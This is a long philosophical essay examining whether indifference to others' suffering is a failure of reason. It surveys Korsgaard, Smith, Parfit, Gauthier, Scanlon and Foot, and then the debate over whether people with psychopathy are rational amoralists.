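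Of selfishness, indifference and cruelty, selfishness is the easiest to see as rational. Economists have built many models around selfish agents, and Hume's critics worried about the knave because he seemed to have a point. Indifference to distant strangers is so common that it hardly stands out, although indifference to someone screaming in the same room does. Cruelty is the hardest to see as rational. Caligula notices the suffering that other people treat as a reason to stop, and he treats it as a reason to go on. An opponent of Hume could reasonably call this a worse mistake than overlooking the reason altogether.

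An objection to one callous agent may not apply to another. The claim that nobody can fully understand suffering and still enjoy it would, if true, rule out Gibbard's Caligula. But a rational psychopath doesn't have to enjoy anyone's suffering, so to show that such a psychopath is irrational, an objector has to show that not caring about suffering involves a mistake.

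## The case that indifference to others is a failure of reason

Christine Korsgaard, Michael Smith, Derek Parfit and David Gauthier each claim that not caring about other people involves a mistake, but their arguments have little else in common. The callous landlord with the freezing tenant is a good test case for all of them, because Williams thought the landlord might have no reason at all to mend her boiler.

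### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Korsgaard follows the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that reason itself requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. Kant's own argument is notoriously hard. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts something close to Kant's conclusion but admits that he doesn't understand the argument well enough to evaluate it. Korsgaard's version, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), is easier to follow:

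1. A person can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. To act, she has to treat something as a reason.
2. What she treats as a reason depends on how she sees herself, for instance as a mother, a doctor or a landlord.
3. She needs some such view of herself only because she is a creature that acts for reasons. Korsgaard calls being such a creature our "humanity".
4. So if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value her own humanity.
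5. Anyone who values her own humanity must value everybody else's.
6. So anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing other people.

The landlord thinks he has a reason to raise the rent because he sees himself as a businessman. If Korsgaard is right, thinking this already commits him to valuing his tenant, so he contradicts himself when he ignores the tenant.

One might doubt that the psychopath has to value his humanity. A diabetic values insulin only because he has diabetes, but he doesn't value the diabetes. Korsgaard would answer that the things we value get their value from our humanity, so it isn't just a condition we happen to be in when we value them.

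The bigger problem is the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone's. The landlord can agree that he must value his own humanity and that, by the same reasoning, the tenant must value hers. He then has a reason to look after himself, and she has a reason to look after herself. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because each person's reason is to look after something of his or her own. These reasons are consistent, just as two parents can each have a special reason to feed their own child. Gibbard's coherent Caligula can take the same position.

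Korsgaard replies that reasons can't be private in this way. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that only he could understand. She thinks reasons are shared in the way that meanings are. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. Korsgaard argues that you can't hear the question as mere noise, and that the stranger has given you a reason to stop even if you carry on.

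This shows only that we can understand each other's reasons. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to let him. Likewise, the landlord could see that the cold gives the tenant an excellent reason to want the boiler mended, and still deny that it gives him a reason to want this too. Korsgaard's argument works only if understanding someone's reason means partly sharing it, which is very close to what she set out to prove.

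### Smith on what fully rational people would want

Smith, an Australian philosopher at Princeton, started from Williams's picture of a person deliberating from the desires he already has. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he added that good deliberation makes a person's desires more general, unified and coherent, and he expected everyone who did this thoroughly to end up wanting the same basic things:

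1. A person has a reason to do whatever he would want himself to do if his beliefs and desires were beyond rational criticism.
2. Desires are open to criticism if they don't fit together under general principles.
3. People who removed every such fault would converge on the same basic desires, such as that people flourish or that everyone receives equal concern and respect.
4. So everyone has a reason to care about others, whatever he happens to want now.

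The convergence has to include every possible rational being. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be accidental, and rational creatures elsewhere might agree on something different.

That makes the third premise very ambitious. Zarpentine, a philosopher at Florida State University, objects that some psychopaths may be fully rational and still not converge with the rest of us, because they lack emotion. He argues that Smith can't reply that they lack true beliefs about what is desirable, because on Smith's theory there are no such truths until we know what rational people would agree on. Zarpentine's psychopaths may turn out to be less rational than he thinks. But an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible agent, and the indifferent agent with w = 0 looks like one.

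Smith replied in 1994 that such a person is intellectually arrogant, since he sticks to his opinion about what is worth wanting when nearly everyone disagrees. Smith also pointed to progress over slavery and women's rights as evidence that moral argument leads people to agree. Zarpentine answers that the amoralist is arrogant only if there is good reason to expect agreement. He also cites the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that sad and sentimental stories had done more for that progress than argument had.

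Smith has since given up the argument. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who have each carefully considered the other's views. One ends up a utilitarian, and the other thinks that morality rests on principles people could agree to. Smith couldn't say which of them had reasoned from credible premises without already knowing which desires ideal reasoners share, and that was what he was trying to establish. He found that he couldn't define intellectual arrogance without the same circularity, and he now calls his attempt a failure.

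### Smith on what an ideal agent must want

Smith's newer argument is an example of constitutivism, the attempt to derive people's reasons from what it is to be an agent. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, sets it out more or less like this:

1. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for being a good one. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals without getting caught.
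2. Agents are such a kind. They use what they know to get what they want, so an ideal agent is as good as possible at both knowing the world and satisfying its desires.
3. These abilities can conflict. An agent that wants to believe something whether or not it is true can satisfy that desire only by damaging its own knowledge. An ideal agent is as coherent as possible, so it has an overriding desire not to interfere with its own knowledge.
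4. The same applies to its future. An ideal agent wants to keep its abilities in working order and not to sabotage its later self.
5. An agent has no direct control over either its later self's mind or other people's, and there is no deep difference between the two cases. So an ideal agent wants to help everyone have these abilities, and not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
6. A person has reason to want whatever the ideal version of him would want. So everyone has reason to help and not to interfere.

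Smith derives much of ordinary morality from this. Suppose a man promises to meet a friend at the cinema and then doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it. He has given her a false belief and wasted an evening she could have spent on something else she wanted. Smith thinks lying, cheating and free-riding are wrong for similar reasons.

A Humean can resist the argument as early as the third premise by saying that we judge an ideal agent on two things, how much it knows and how well it gets what it wants, and that improving one sometimes worsens the other. Smith thinks this is the Humean's best reply, but he answers that we should prefer an account on which the ideal agent's mind contains less conflict.

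But the step from later selves to other people matters most here, and it looks weak. A landlord who plans to retire on his rents needs to still be a competent landlord in ten years. He needs nothing comparable from a stranger in the next town. Smith could point out that an ideal agent protects its later self even if that self will have quite different aims, so the later self's usefulness can't explain why the agent protects it. A callous agent could then ask why it should protect a later self with different aims.

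Smith now argues from robustness instead. He thinks that, other things equal, the best theory of ideal agents is the one that makes their success depend least on luck. An ideal agent with no concern for others succeeds only if other people happen to want compatible things, or are too weak or too far away to interfere. If all ideal agents want to help and not interfere, each of them is much more secure.

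But other agents' restraint is what protects an agent here, not its own. Every burglar in Smith's example would have a safer career if burglars never robbed one another, but a man who robs his colleagues and gets away with it isn't a worse burglar. Smith answers that an agent is ideal partly because it lives among other ideal agents, so its own restraint always comes with everyone else's. That sounds more like a standard for a good community than for a good agent. Smith says that the comparison doesn't prove his conception of an ideal agent to be the best one, and he leaves that argument for later.

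David Enoch raised the best-known objection to constitutivism in 2006. Suppose someone proves that all agents have certain aims. A callous creature could reply that it must then be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without those aims, and ask why it should want to be an agent instead. Similarly, chess players have to try to checkmate each other, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to play chess.

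Constitutivists usually answer that nobody can opt out of agency as one can opt out of chess, because only agents can even ask for a reason. Enoch's critics disagree about how well this answer works. A creature that cannot stop being an agent might still have no reason to be a good one. In *Constitutivism*, a chapter on Smith, Enoch grants that the general idea is natural and attractive, since it promises to explain reasons without anything mysterious.

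Smith's version is less exposed to the objection in one way, because he attributes the desires to help and not interfere only to *ideal* agents. The landlord can't escape by calling himself a shmagent, since he is plainly an agent, just not an ideal one. He can still ask why he should care about being ideal. Smith would reply that "what I have reason to want" just means "what my ideal self would want", so the question is settled by definition. But this reply works only if that is what we mean by a reason. Michael Bukoski has pressed this complaint, and he also charges that Smith's premises about ideal agents are indefensible. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith against both criticisms.

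### Parfit and Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit, a British philosopher, looked for a preference that is perfectly consistent and that hardly anyone could believe to be rational. His example, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), was the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and who would choose an hour of agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his and will hurt just as much as on any other day, and he has no odd theories about Tuesdays. When the day comes, he hates the pain as much as anyone would. (This is where he differs from Street's Indy.)

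Parfit's example can support an argument against callousness:

1. The man's preferences are consistent, and none of them rests on a false belief.
2. His preference for the agony is irrational.
3. So a consistent and well-informed preference can be irrational in itself.
4. The best explanation is that what agony is like gives him a reason to avoid it, and that the day of the week does nothing to weaken this reason.
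5. What agony is like also gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, no matter whose it is.
6. So an agent that is indifferent to other people's agony is failing to respond to a reason.

A person can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. The day of the week doesn't change anything important about a pain, but whose pain it is might matter a great deal. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that the distinction between one person and another was "real and fundamental", and he never found a way to prove that an egoist is irrational. The two cases also differ because the Tuesday man will suffer from his own choice and wish on Tuesday that he had picked the pinprick, while the landlord will never feel his tenant's pain.

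Parfit replied that the boundary between people is less deep than Sidgwick supposed. A man's connection to himself in forty years consists largely of memories, intentions and traits of character, which fade by degrees. If he has reason to care about the old man he will become, with whom he shares so little, it is hard to see why he should have no reason to care about his neighbour. This weakens the objection, but an egoist could draw the opposite conclusion and stop caring about his own old age.

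Parfit held that people often have sufficient reason to do either what is best for themselves or what is best for everyone, so he didn't think reason requires complete impartiality. In the earlier formula, w = 0 is a mistake but w needn't be 1. This is more believable than a view that requires complete impartiality, but it doesn't give an exact answer to the Humean's question about how much weight is enough.

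Smith objects to the theory of reasons behind the argument. Parfit held that a reason is something that counts in favour of an attitude or act, and that nobody can explain the idea further. Smith thinks we can explain it for beliefs, because a fact is a reason for a belief if it supports the belief's truth. But desires, as Hume pointed out, aren't true or false, so Parfit needs to explain how facts can support them. Parfit's defenders can answer that we understand what it means for agony to be worth avoiding. It would be odd to give up that judgement for lack of a definition. The Tuesday man also remains a serious problem for anyone who thinks rationality is only coherence.

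### Gauthier on becoming a cooperator

Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, accepted most of what Humeans say about reason. His agents may want anything, need not care about each other, and try to maximize their utility. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that they would still benefit from becoming trustworthy. As *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts, he began with an objection that Thomas Hobbes tries to answer in *Leviathan*. Hobbes gives it to a character called the Foole, who, much like Hume's knave, thinks it reasonable to break an agreement when doing so benefits him.

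Gauthier's test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose that each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets 1/3 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two agents who simply maximise their payoffs both defect and get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each by cooperating.

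Gauthier proposed a different type of agent, the "constrained maximiser", or cooperator for short. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, stresses that such an agent is no pushover. It estimates how likely the other agent is to do its part, and it cooperates only if it expects to do better than it would if nobody cooperated. The argument then runs:

1. It is rational to have whichever disposition brings the highest expected utility.
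2. People are "translucent", meaning that others can tell what they are like imperfectly but better than by guessing.
3. If cooperators recognise each other often enough, and defectors fool them rarely enough, cooperators do better than defectors.
4. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
5. So in those conditions it is rational to cooperate, even at the moment when defecting would pay more.

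The third premise can be settled by arithmetic. Let r be the proportion of cooperators in the population, p the chance that two cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a defector who meets a cooperator exploits it. In all other meetings both agents defect. The payoff is u″ = 2/3 for mutual cooperation and u′ = 1/3 for mutual defection.

A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r, and gets u″ with probability p and u′ otherwise. It meets a defector with probability 1 − r, and gets 0 with probability q and u′ otherwise. On average it gets

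u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A defector gets 1 when it fools a cooperator, which happens with probability rq, and u′ the rest of the time. Its average is

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Cooperators therefore do better when

rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′

Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

With these payoffs the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. Cooperation therefore gets much harder to justify as cooperators get rarer:

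| Share of cooperators (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

Suppose that half the population cooperates, that cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time, and that defectors fool them 20% of the time. Then p/q is 4, and cooperators average 0.43 while defectors average 0.40. If defectors fool them 40% of the time, p/q falls to 2, and cooperators average 0.40 while defectors average 0.47.

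Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds to the formula the possibility that agents exploit each other by accident. He argues that even this improved version may work only for a single agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing rationally what kind of agent to be, nobody can treat r as fixed.

A skilled deceiver can escape Gauthier's argument more easily, because q is an average over all defectors. Suppose a man who can fool cooperators 90% of the time joins the population in which p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. He would average 1/3 + (0.5 × 0.9 × 2/3), or 0.63, as a defector, but only 0.43 as a cooperator. Even if cooperators always recognised each other and were never fooled, they would average only 0.5. In this population, anyone who can fool cooperators more than 30% of the time does better by defecting. Charm and skill at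 manipulation are among the traits on Hare's checklist, so Gauthier's argument may be weakest against the people who most need persuading.

Cooperators do have a strong incentive to get better at spotting defectors, as Gauthier replied, but defectors have just as strong an incentive to get better at hiding.

The fourth premise is also doubtful. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes how Gauthier argues from the claim that it is rational to acquire a moral disposition to the claim that it is rational to act morally towards others who have it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that Gauthier concedes that a moral act may be worse for the agent, and that the agent may know this. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats won't work on him. It was rational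 to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. This seems a clear counterexample to Gauthier's view that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, also finds Gauthier's defence flawed, and concludes that people may sometimes have to be either immoral or irrational. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing rational cooperators as maximisers who hold themselves back.

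Even if every premise of Gauthier's argument were true, the agent would still not care about anyone. It would keep its agreements for its own payoff, with w at zero, so the argument is about how a rational psychopath should behave, not whether there could be one. The argument also gives no reason to protect people who have nothing to offer. If the tenant can't benefit the landlord or detect his intentions, he loses nothing by letting her freeze. Smith similarly objects that, on Gauthier's view, only people with translucent minds have moral obligations, which would excuse many normal adults.

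### Scanlon on missing a reason without being irrational

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon agrees with Parfit that the landlord is missing a reason but doesn't think that this makes him irrational. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he uses "irrational" only for people who fall short by their own standards. A woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to see a doctor but doesn't intend to go is irrational in this sense. The landlord wrongly judges that the tenant's discomfort gives him no reason to do anything, but his intention to do nothing is consistent with that judgement.

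Scanlon thinks we can still criticise the landlord morally, because his conduct shows that he gives her suffering no weight. This makes him different from a lion, which can't judge whether something is a reason. A rational creature can understand that an act will hurt somebody and conclude that this doesn't matter. Critics reply that a person who has never been able to grasp moral reasons hasn't rejected them, so his indifference isn't an insult to anyone. Wonderly describes this as a dispute over whether responsibility requires only rational competence or moral competence as well.

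Scanlon also argues against Williams's view that the landlord may be cruel without having a reason to change. If the landlord's failure to see the tenant's suffering as a reason is a deficiency, Scanlon says, then the suffering must be a reason for him, because otherwise he would be missing nothing. A Humean might answer that a man with no ear for music is missing something too, and he has no reason to sit through concerts that bore him. Scanlon would presumably say that the tenant has a claim on the landlord that concerts don't have on anyone. That seems true, but it is a moral claim, and the Humean was asking whether moral claims give reasons to people who don't care about them.

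### Foot on human reason

The British philosopher Philippa Foot changed sides on this question. In a 1972 paper that Zarpentine quotes, she asked why an indifferent, amoral man couldn't treat the "should" of morality as most of us treat the "should" of etiquette. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that such a man's practical reason is defective. She based this on how we judge other living things. An oak without deep roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. Human beings live by trusting and helping one another, so in her view a person who sees no reason to do these things has a defect in how he reasons about what to do.

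An account of psychopathy inspired by Foot's later view treats moral rationality as a specifically human ability that depends on empathy, on developing feelings of benevolence and on a resistance to causing harm. Kant, by contrast, saw moral reason as impersonal and the same for any rational being. Sentimentalists such as the psychologist James Blair also give empathy a central role, but they don't treat moral understanding as a form of rationality. On the Foot-inspired account, people with psychopathy centrally lack moral rationality, whether or not they are irrational in other ways.

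A Humean will suspect that this only relabels a missing feeling as a failure of reason. A wolf that learned to think might notice that wolves hunt in packs and still ask why it should. Foot had a good reply: people can ask the same question about prudence. A man who doesn't care about his old age can ask why he should save for it, and most philosophers still call him irrational. If they are justified in that, it isn't obvious why they can't say the same about someone who ignores other people. But a consistent Humean will decline to call either person irrational. Foot's standard also comes from how human beings live, so a callous Martian from a solitary species might have nothing wrong with it.

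### Incoherence or blindness

Only Korsgaard and Smith claim that the callous agent is incoherent. Korsgaard argues that whenever he acts for a reason, he takes on commitments that his indifference to others contradicts. Smith argues that his desires lack the coherence that agency requires of an ideal agent. If either argument worked, a rational psychopath would be impossible. But both have trouble showing that an agent's concern for itself requires concern for others.

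Parfit, Scanlon and Foot argue instead that a callous agent fails to recognize certain reasons. They can all accept that such an agent might be perfectly coherent, but they disagree about whether to call the agent irrational. Their position is easier to defend than the charge of incoherence, provided that some reasons don't depend on what an agent wants. Gauthier criticizes callousness only as a bad strategy, and his criticism applies only to agents who can't hide their callousness.

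## The dispute over whether real psychopaths are rational amoralists

Zavaliy and Zarpentine treat people with psychopathy as real examples of the callous but rational agents that Humeans imagine. If they are right, philosophers don't need Hume's knave to show that such agents are possible. But other philosophers conclude from the same case histories that people with psychopathy reason badly about their own lives as well as about morality.

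Much of this dispute is about the rational amoralist, a rational agent who understands morality and makes moral judgements but isn't motivated by them. In 1989 the American philosopher David Brink used this character to argue against "internalism", the view that anyone who judges an act wrong must have some motive not to do it. Smith holds a weaker version, on which a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. His view allows for a depressed man who thinks he ought to visit his mother but feels no inclination to go, because depression can make people irrational, but a perfectly rational man who thought the same and felt no inclination would be a counterexample.

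A psychopath can be rational without being a rational amoralist. Someone who had never grasped what people mean by "wrong" couldn't make moral judgements, and so wouldn't be an amoralist, but could still be consistent, well informed and indifferent to everyone else.

### The sentimentalist argument

Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols, both American philosophers, use psychopathy to defend sentimentalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation rest essentially on emotion. They disagree about some details, but the argument they share is roughly this:

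1. People with psychopathy reason about as well as anyone else.
2. They lack certain emotions.
3. They are morally impaired.
4. The missing emotions explain the moral impairment.
5. So morality rests on emotion and not on reason.

According to Wonderly, Prinz thinks that psychopaths feel little fear or sadness, and that a person who hardly feels these emotions can't acquire guilt or become distressed at other people's distress, and so can't make moral judgements. Such a person might know that everyone else calls theft wrong, much as an atheist knows what counts as a sin.

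Nichols (2002), in *Norms with feeling*, tries to explain why people treat hitting someone as worse than breaking a convention, such as a school's rule against pyjamas. He proposes that moral judgement takes both information about which acts are forbidden and an emotional mechanism that reacts to some of those acts. This predicts that people will treat a rule as more than a convention if breaking it provokes strong feelings, even if nobody gets hurt. He tested this with disgusting behaviour, such as spitting at the table, and people did distinguish it from ordinary bad manners in the same ways that they distinguish moral offences. On his view, someone with psychopathy has the information but lacks the normal emotional reaction to suffering.

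Nichols also has a good argument against blaming poor reasoning. Very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can tell moral rules from conventions, so it can't take much reasoning. It would be strange if an adult of normal intelligence failed because he wasn't rational enough.

Even if all of this is right, it may show only that people need emotions to *learn* morality. May (2018) allows in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* that feelings may be necessary for normal moral development and motivation, but denies that mature moral judgement needs them. Similarly, most people learn to speak by hearing others, but someone who goes deaf at forty can still talk. Eggers (2022) objects in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* to Prinz's further claim that moral judgements are made up of emotions. He finds no compelling evidence that emotions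 are either necessary or sufficient for moral judgement, and argues that Prinz's claim wouldn't follow even if they were both. That seems right, since two things can always occur together, as hearts and kidneys might, without one being made of the other.

Moral rationalists hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason, or that moral judgement depends essentially on rational capacities. They have mostly attacked other parts of the argument. Some deny that people with psychopathy reason well, and others deny that we can separate emotion from reason in the way the conclusion requires. More recent critics, who aren't necessarily rationalists, doubt that people with psychopathy are morally impaired at all.

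### Maibom on breaches of practical reason

Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, denies that people with psychopathy reason well. She takes her five requirements on anyone who wills an end from Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher who follows Kant. Maibom argues that people with psychopathy breach these requirements because they are impulsive and inattentive, overrate their own abilities, and have trouble changing what they do when it starts to go badly. Imagine a man with these weaknesses who says that he is going to be a lawyer:

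- *Necessary means.* He has to pass an entrance exam, but he skips it because a friend suggests a trip to the coast.
- *Sufficient means.* He retakes the exam without studying, because he thinks that his charm and intelligence will be enough.
- *Making means available.* He needs money for the fees and spends his wages on the day he gets them.
- *Consistent intentions.* He also intends to live on forged cheques, and a conviction for forgery would keep him out of the profession.
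- *Foreseeable results.* The police have caught him twice, and he forges the next cheque in the same way.

Maibom connects these failures to morality through Kant's test for whether a principle of action is acceptable. Suppose I plan to borrow money by making a promise to repay it that I don't intend to keep. Kant asks whether I could still carry out my plan if everyone acted on the same principle. I couldn't, because nobody would believe such promises, so nobody would lend me money. To see this, I have to work out the consequences of an action and whether my means would still be available. Someone who can't do this reliably for his own plans will probably do it badly for an imaginary world in which everyone acts as he does.

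Maibom concludes that rationalists can explain the moral failings of people with psychopathy as well as sentimentalists can. This modest conclusion, if correct, would be enough to stop sentimentalists from claiming that psychopathy favors their view. Jurjako and Malatesti have replied that a person who doesn't notice a means to their end isn't failing to will it. The case that people with psychopathy are irrational depends partly on whether this reply is right.

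Nichols's point about children is a serious problem for Maibom's explanation. Four-year-olds are impulsive, boastful and bad at planning, yet they know that hitting is worse than wearing pyjamas to school. They surely don't learn this by imagining a world in which everyone hits. Many adults with attention disorders lose track of their plans but are kind. So Maibom would have to explain why these weaknesses make some people callous and not others. Wonderly similarly asks why people with psychopathy seem so much worse at morality than at practical reasoning in general.

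A person fixated on a goal might forget other people's welfare along with his own safety. This could explain a sudden assault, but it doesn't explain well a fraud in which a man spends six months winning a widow's trust, because he has to pay close attention to her the whole time.

### Kennett, Litton and Watson on being an agent over time

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett questions whether a lack of empathy explains the moral failings of people with psychopathy. She points out that researchers have also described autism as a lack of empathy, yet autistic people don't seem to be amoral. Following Kant, she argues that the core moral motive is a concern to act in accordance with reason. Many autistic people have this concern, but she thinks people with psychopathy are indifferent to reason.

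The comparison is weaker than it looks, because recognising distress is different from caring about it. An autistic woman may have trouble telling that her friend is upset but care a great deal once she finds out. A sentimentalist can say that morality depends on caring about others' distress, and that this woman does care.

Kennett also argues that people with psychopathy are at best rational in the short term, because they have no coherent conception of their ends over time and their goals are often fleeting and unrealistic. Wonderly gives the example of a man who plans to become a professional athlete and later the same day decides to be a doctor, with no training for either and no plan to get any. Kennett thinks a rational agent must do more than work out how to get what he wants. He must also be able to ask whether a desire gives him a reason to act, and to control himself accordingly.

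With the philosopher Steve Matthews, Kennett extended this into an argument that rational amoralists probably don't exist:

1. To live as one agent over many years, a person has to resist some desires for the sake of longer-term aims, and to see facts about his future as reasons now.
2. The abilities that make this possible are the same ones that make a person responsive to moral claims.
3. So someone who can't respond to moral claims will probably also fail to hold his own life together.
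4. People with psychopathy do fail at this, as their self-destructive behaviour and contradictory speech show.

(Kennett and Matthews later suggested that these people have trouble mentally placing themselves in the past and future.)

Even if planning and moral sensitivity use the same abilities, a person can use those abilities only for planning. Hume's knave resists temptation for the sake of his reputation and makes plans years ahead. He could understand his neighbour's complaint, ask himself whether it gives him a reason to stop, and decide that it doesn't. Kennett and Matthews need to show that he couldn't reason like this, or that he would be making a mistake. Planning and moral sensitivity usually develop at about the same age, but this doesn't show either, since children learn a lot of unrelated things around then.

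Tieu (2012), in *Moral Competence and the Psychopath*, also objects that Kennett's requirement of a coherent life story is too strict. It implies that young children and people with severe amnesia can't make moral judgements, though both can think about whether an act is right. Tieu separates the ability to make moral judgements from the ability to be a moral agent. On his distinction, a person with psychopathy might judge correctly that stealing is wrong but be unable to organise his life around that judgement or any other, which would make him an amoralist but not a rational one.

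Paul Litton, an American legal scholar, makes a similar claim in *Responsibility status of the psychopath* (2008). He argues that there is little left to disagree about in the dispute over whether responsibility requires moral competence or only rational competence, because anyone who can fully govern himself by reasons can also understand moral considerations and act on them. If someone can't grasp moral reasons, we should expect wider faults in his reasoning, and Litton thinks that research on psychopathy has found them.

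Litton's view predicts that the less a person can grasp moral reasons, the worse he should be at running his life, and this is one of its attractions. But Litton's claim is about what people are able to do, so it doesn't rule out a woman who understands moral considerations and could act on them, yet never does because she doesn't care. She could be a rational psychopath, and Litton could agree that she is fully responsible for her actions.

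The American philosopher Gary Watson thinks that people with psychopathy fail at both morality and prudence because they can't value anything. Valuing, in his sense, goes beyond wanting because it includes having standards that a person uses to criticise and correct himself. A violinist who values playing well is annoyed by a sloppy passage even if nobody heard it, while one who only wants applause is happy as long as he gets it. In Wonderly's account of Watson, people with psychopathy can see other people's moral demands only as pressure, which gives them a reason to comply when it is useful. Without standards, they would also have nothing to hold them to their plans when their desires change.

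Watson's account is simpler than Maibom's because it explains both kinds of failure by one incapacity, but it is also easier to refute. A forger who discards a banknote because the engraving isn't good enough holds himself to a standard, however little he cares about his victims. If there are callous people like this, Watson could say only that they don't value other people, which would not explain their imprudence.

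### Emotion as part of responding to reasons

Rationalists can also accept that people with psychopathy have an emotional problem and argue that it is also a problem with their reason. Kennett notes that even Kant thought certain feelings make people receptive to reason. One such feeling may be the discomfort most people feel when they notice they have contradicted themselves. Maibom makes a similar point about Prinz's account. If someone with little fear or sadness can't learn morality through reward and punishment, the emotional problem has damaged his ability to learn from experience, which is a rational ability.

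Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks this defends rationalism better than the claim that psychopaths' main problem is poor reasoning. He draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area behind the eyes. One patient, whom Damasio called Elliot, still did well on intelligence tests after surgeons removed a tumour, but he lost his job, his savings and his marriage through a series of terrible decisions. He could describe his options and their likely results but felt almost nothing about them.

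Damasio's explanation is that people normally rely on "somatic markers", bodily feelings linked to past results. Suppose a woman loses money to a smooth-talking business partner and feels sick about it. Her brain connects the feeling to that kind of deal. When someone similar makes her an offer, a faint version of the feeling comes back before she has thought it through, and she drops the offer or looks at it more carefully. Without such feelings, she would have to work through every option in the same detached way, and knowing that a choice was bad might have little effect on what she did.

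If Damasio is right, emotions help people respond to reasons they already accept. So the sentimentalist can't conclude that psychopaths' problem isn't a failure of rationality just because it is emotional. Coates's defence also has the advantage of fitting with psychopaths' good scores on intelligence tests.

But somatic markers mostly reflect what has gone badly for the person who has them. The landlord from the earlier sections might feel sick at the thought of a lawsuit and feel nothing about his tenant's cold flat. His markers would be working properly, and he would be a competent egoist. To show that he is failing to respond to a reason, Coates would need to show that the tenant's suffering is a reason for him, which is what Parfit and Williams disagreed about. A Humean can also accept everything Damasio found, since Hume never thought that people could make decisions without feelings.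 Kennett's appeal to discomfort at contradiction has the same limitation, since a mathematician might hate inconsistency and still not care about other people.

According to Wonderly, the philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that brain-damaged patients like Elliot refute internalism, because they still make normal moral judgements but are no longer inclined to act on them. These patients may well be amoralists, but they are poor examples of *rational* amoralists, since many of them manage their own affairs as badly as Elliot did.

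In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris uses one of Damasio's cases to argue against the idea that weak emotion explains psychopathy. After a severe brain injury, a patient lay awake without speaking, and when she recovered, she explained that she had had nothing to say and nothing had mattered to her. Sackris argues that people whose emotions were generally weak would have trouble choosing anything, even what to eat, whereas people with psychopathy are supposed to be impulsive and promiscuous.

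That is a good objection to the view that people with psychopathy have hardly any feelings, but not to a sentimentalist who thinks they lack only a few. Someone can love fast cars and still be unmoved by other people's tears. Larsen also criticises emotional theories for assuming that the feelings are absent, and thinks that people with psychopathy differ from others in degree.

### Irrationality, or strange ends and little concern for the future

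Kennett thinks that people with psychopathy often use means out of all proportion to what they want, and Hare's beer robber is the obvious example. She and Matthews call what he did stupid as well as immoral, and they are surely right, but a stupid act can still be coherent.

Suppose the party lasts four hours and going home for his wallet would make him miss half an hour of it. If he cares only about tonight's fun, and not at all about the attendant, robbery is the better choice as long as his chance of being arrested before the party starts is below one in eight. But if he cares about the next five years as much as he cares about tonight, even a 10% chance of a five-year sentence is equivalent to an average of six months in prison, which is far worse than missing half an hour of a party.

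Most of the other failures that rationalists describe also count as incoherent only if the person has certain aims and beliefs:

| Conduct | Incoherent if | Coherent if |
|---|---|---|
| Robs a petrol station to save a walk | He knows the risk and cares more about staying free | He cares only about tonight and thinks arrest tonight is unlikely |
| Decides to be a doctor and does nothing about it | He still intends to be one and believes that he has to start now | He has changed his mind, or was only daydreaming |
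| Repeats something that got him punished | He expects the same punishment and minds it more than he wants the gain | He doesn't mind it much, or hasn't noticed that it will happen again |
| Never asks whether his desires are worth satisfying | He believes that he ought to ask and doesn't | He has never thought that he ought to |

The last row matters for Kennett because she says that someone who *can't* reflect on his desires isn't a rational agent at all. Even if she is right, someone who lacks an ability isn't necessarily using it badly. We don't call a two-year-old irrational for not examining her desires. Wonderly points out that some philosophers would see a failure to reflect as a failure to exercise one rational capacity, not as irrationality.

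A man with an inflated opinion of himself is a better example for the rationalists. If he has failed at everything he has tried and still believes he could become a surgeon within months, his beliefs don't fit his evidence, and unusual goals can't excuse that. Rationalists can also argue that the explanations that make a psychopath's behavior coherent become less believable as more of them are needed. A man who keeps going back to prison may never mind the prospect, but if he begs his lawyer for a shorter sentence each time, he probably minds it a lot.

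### Anecdotes and the philosophers who rely on them

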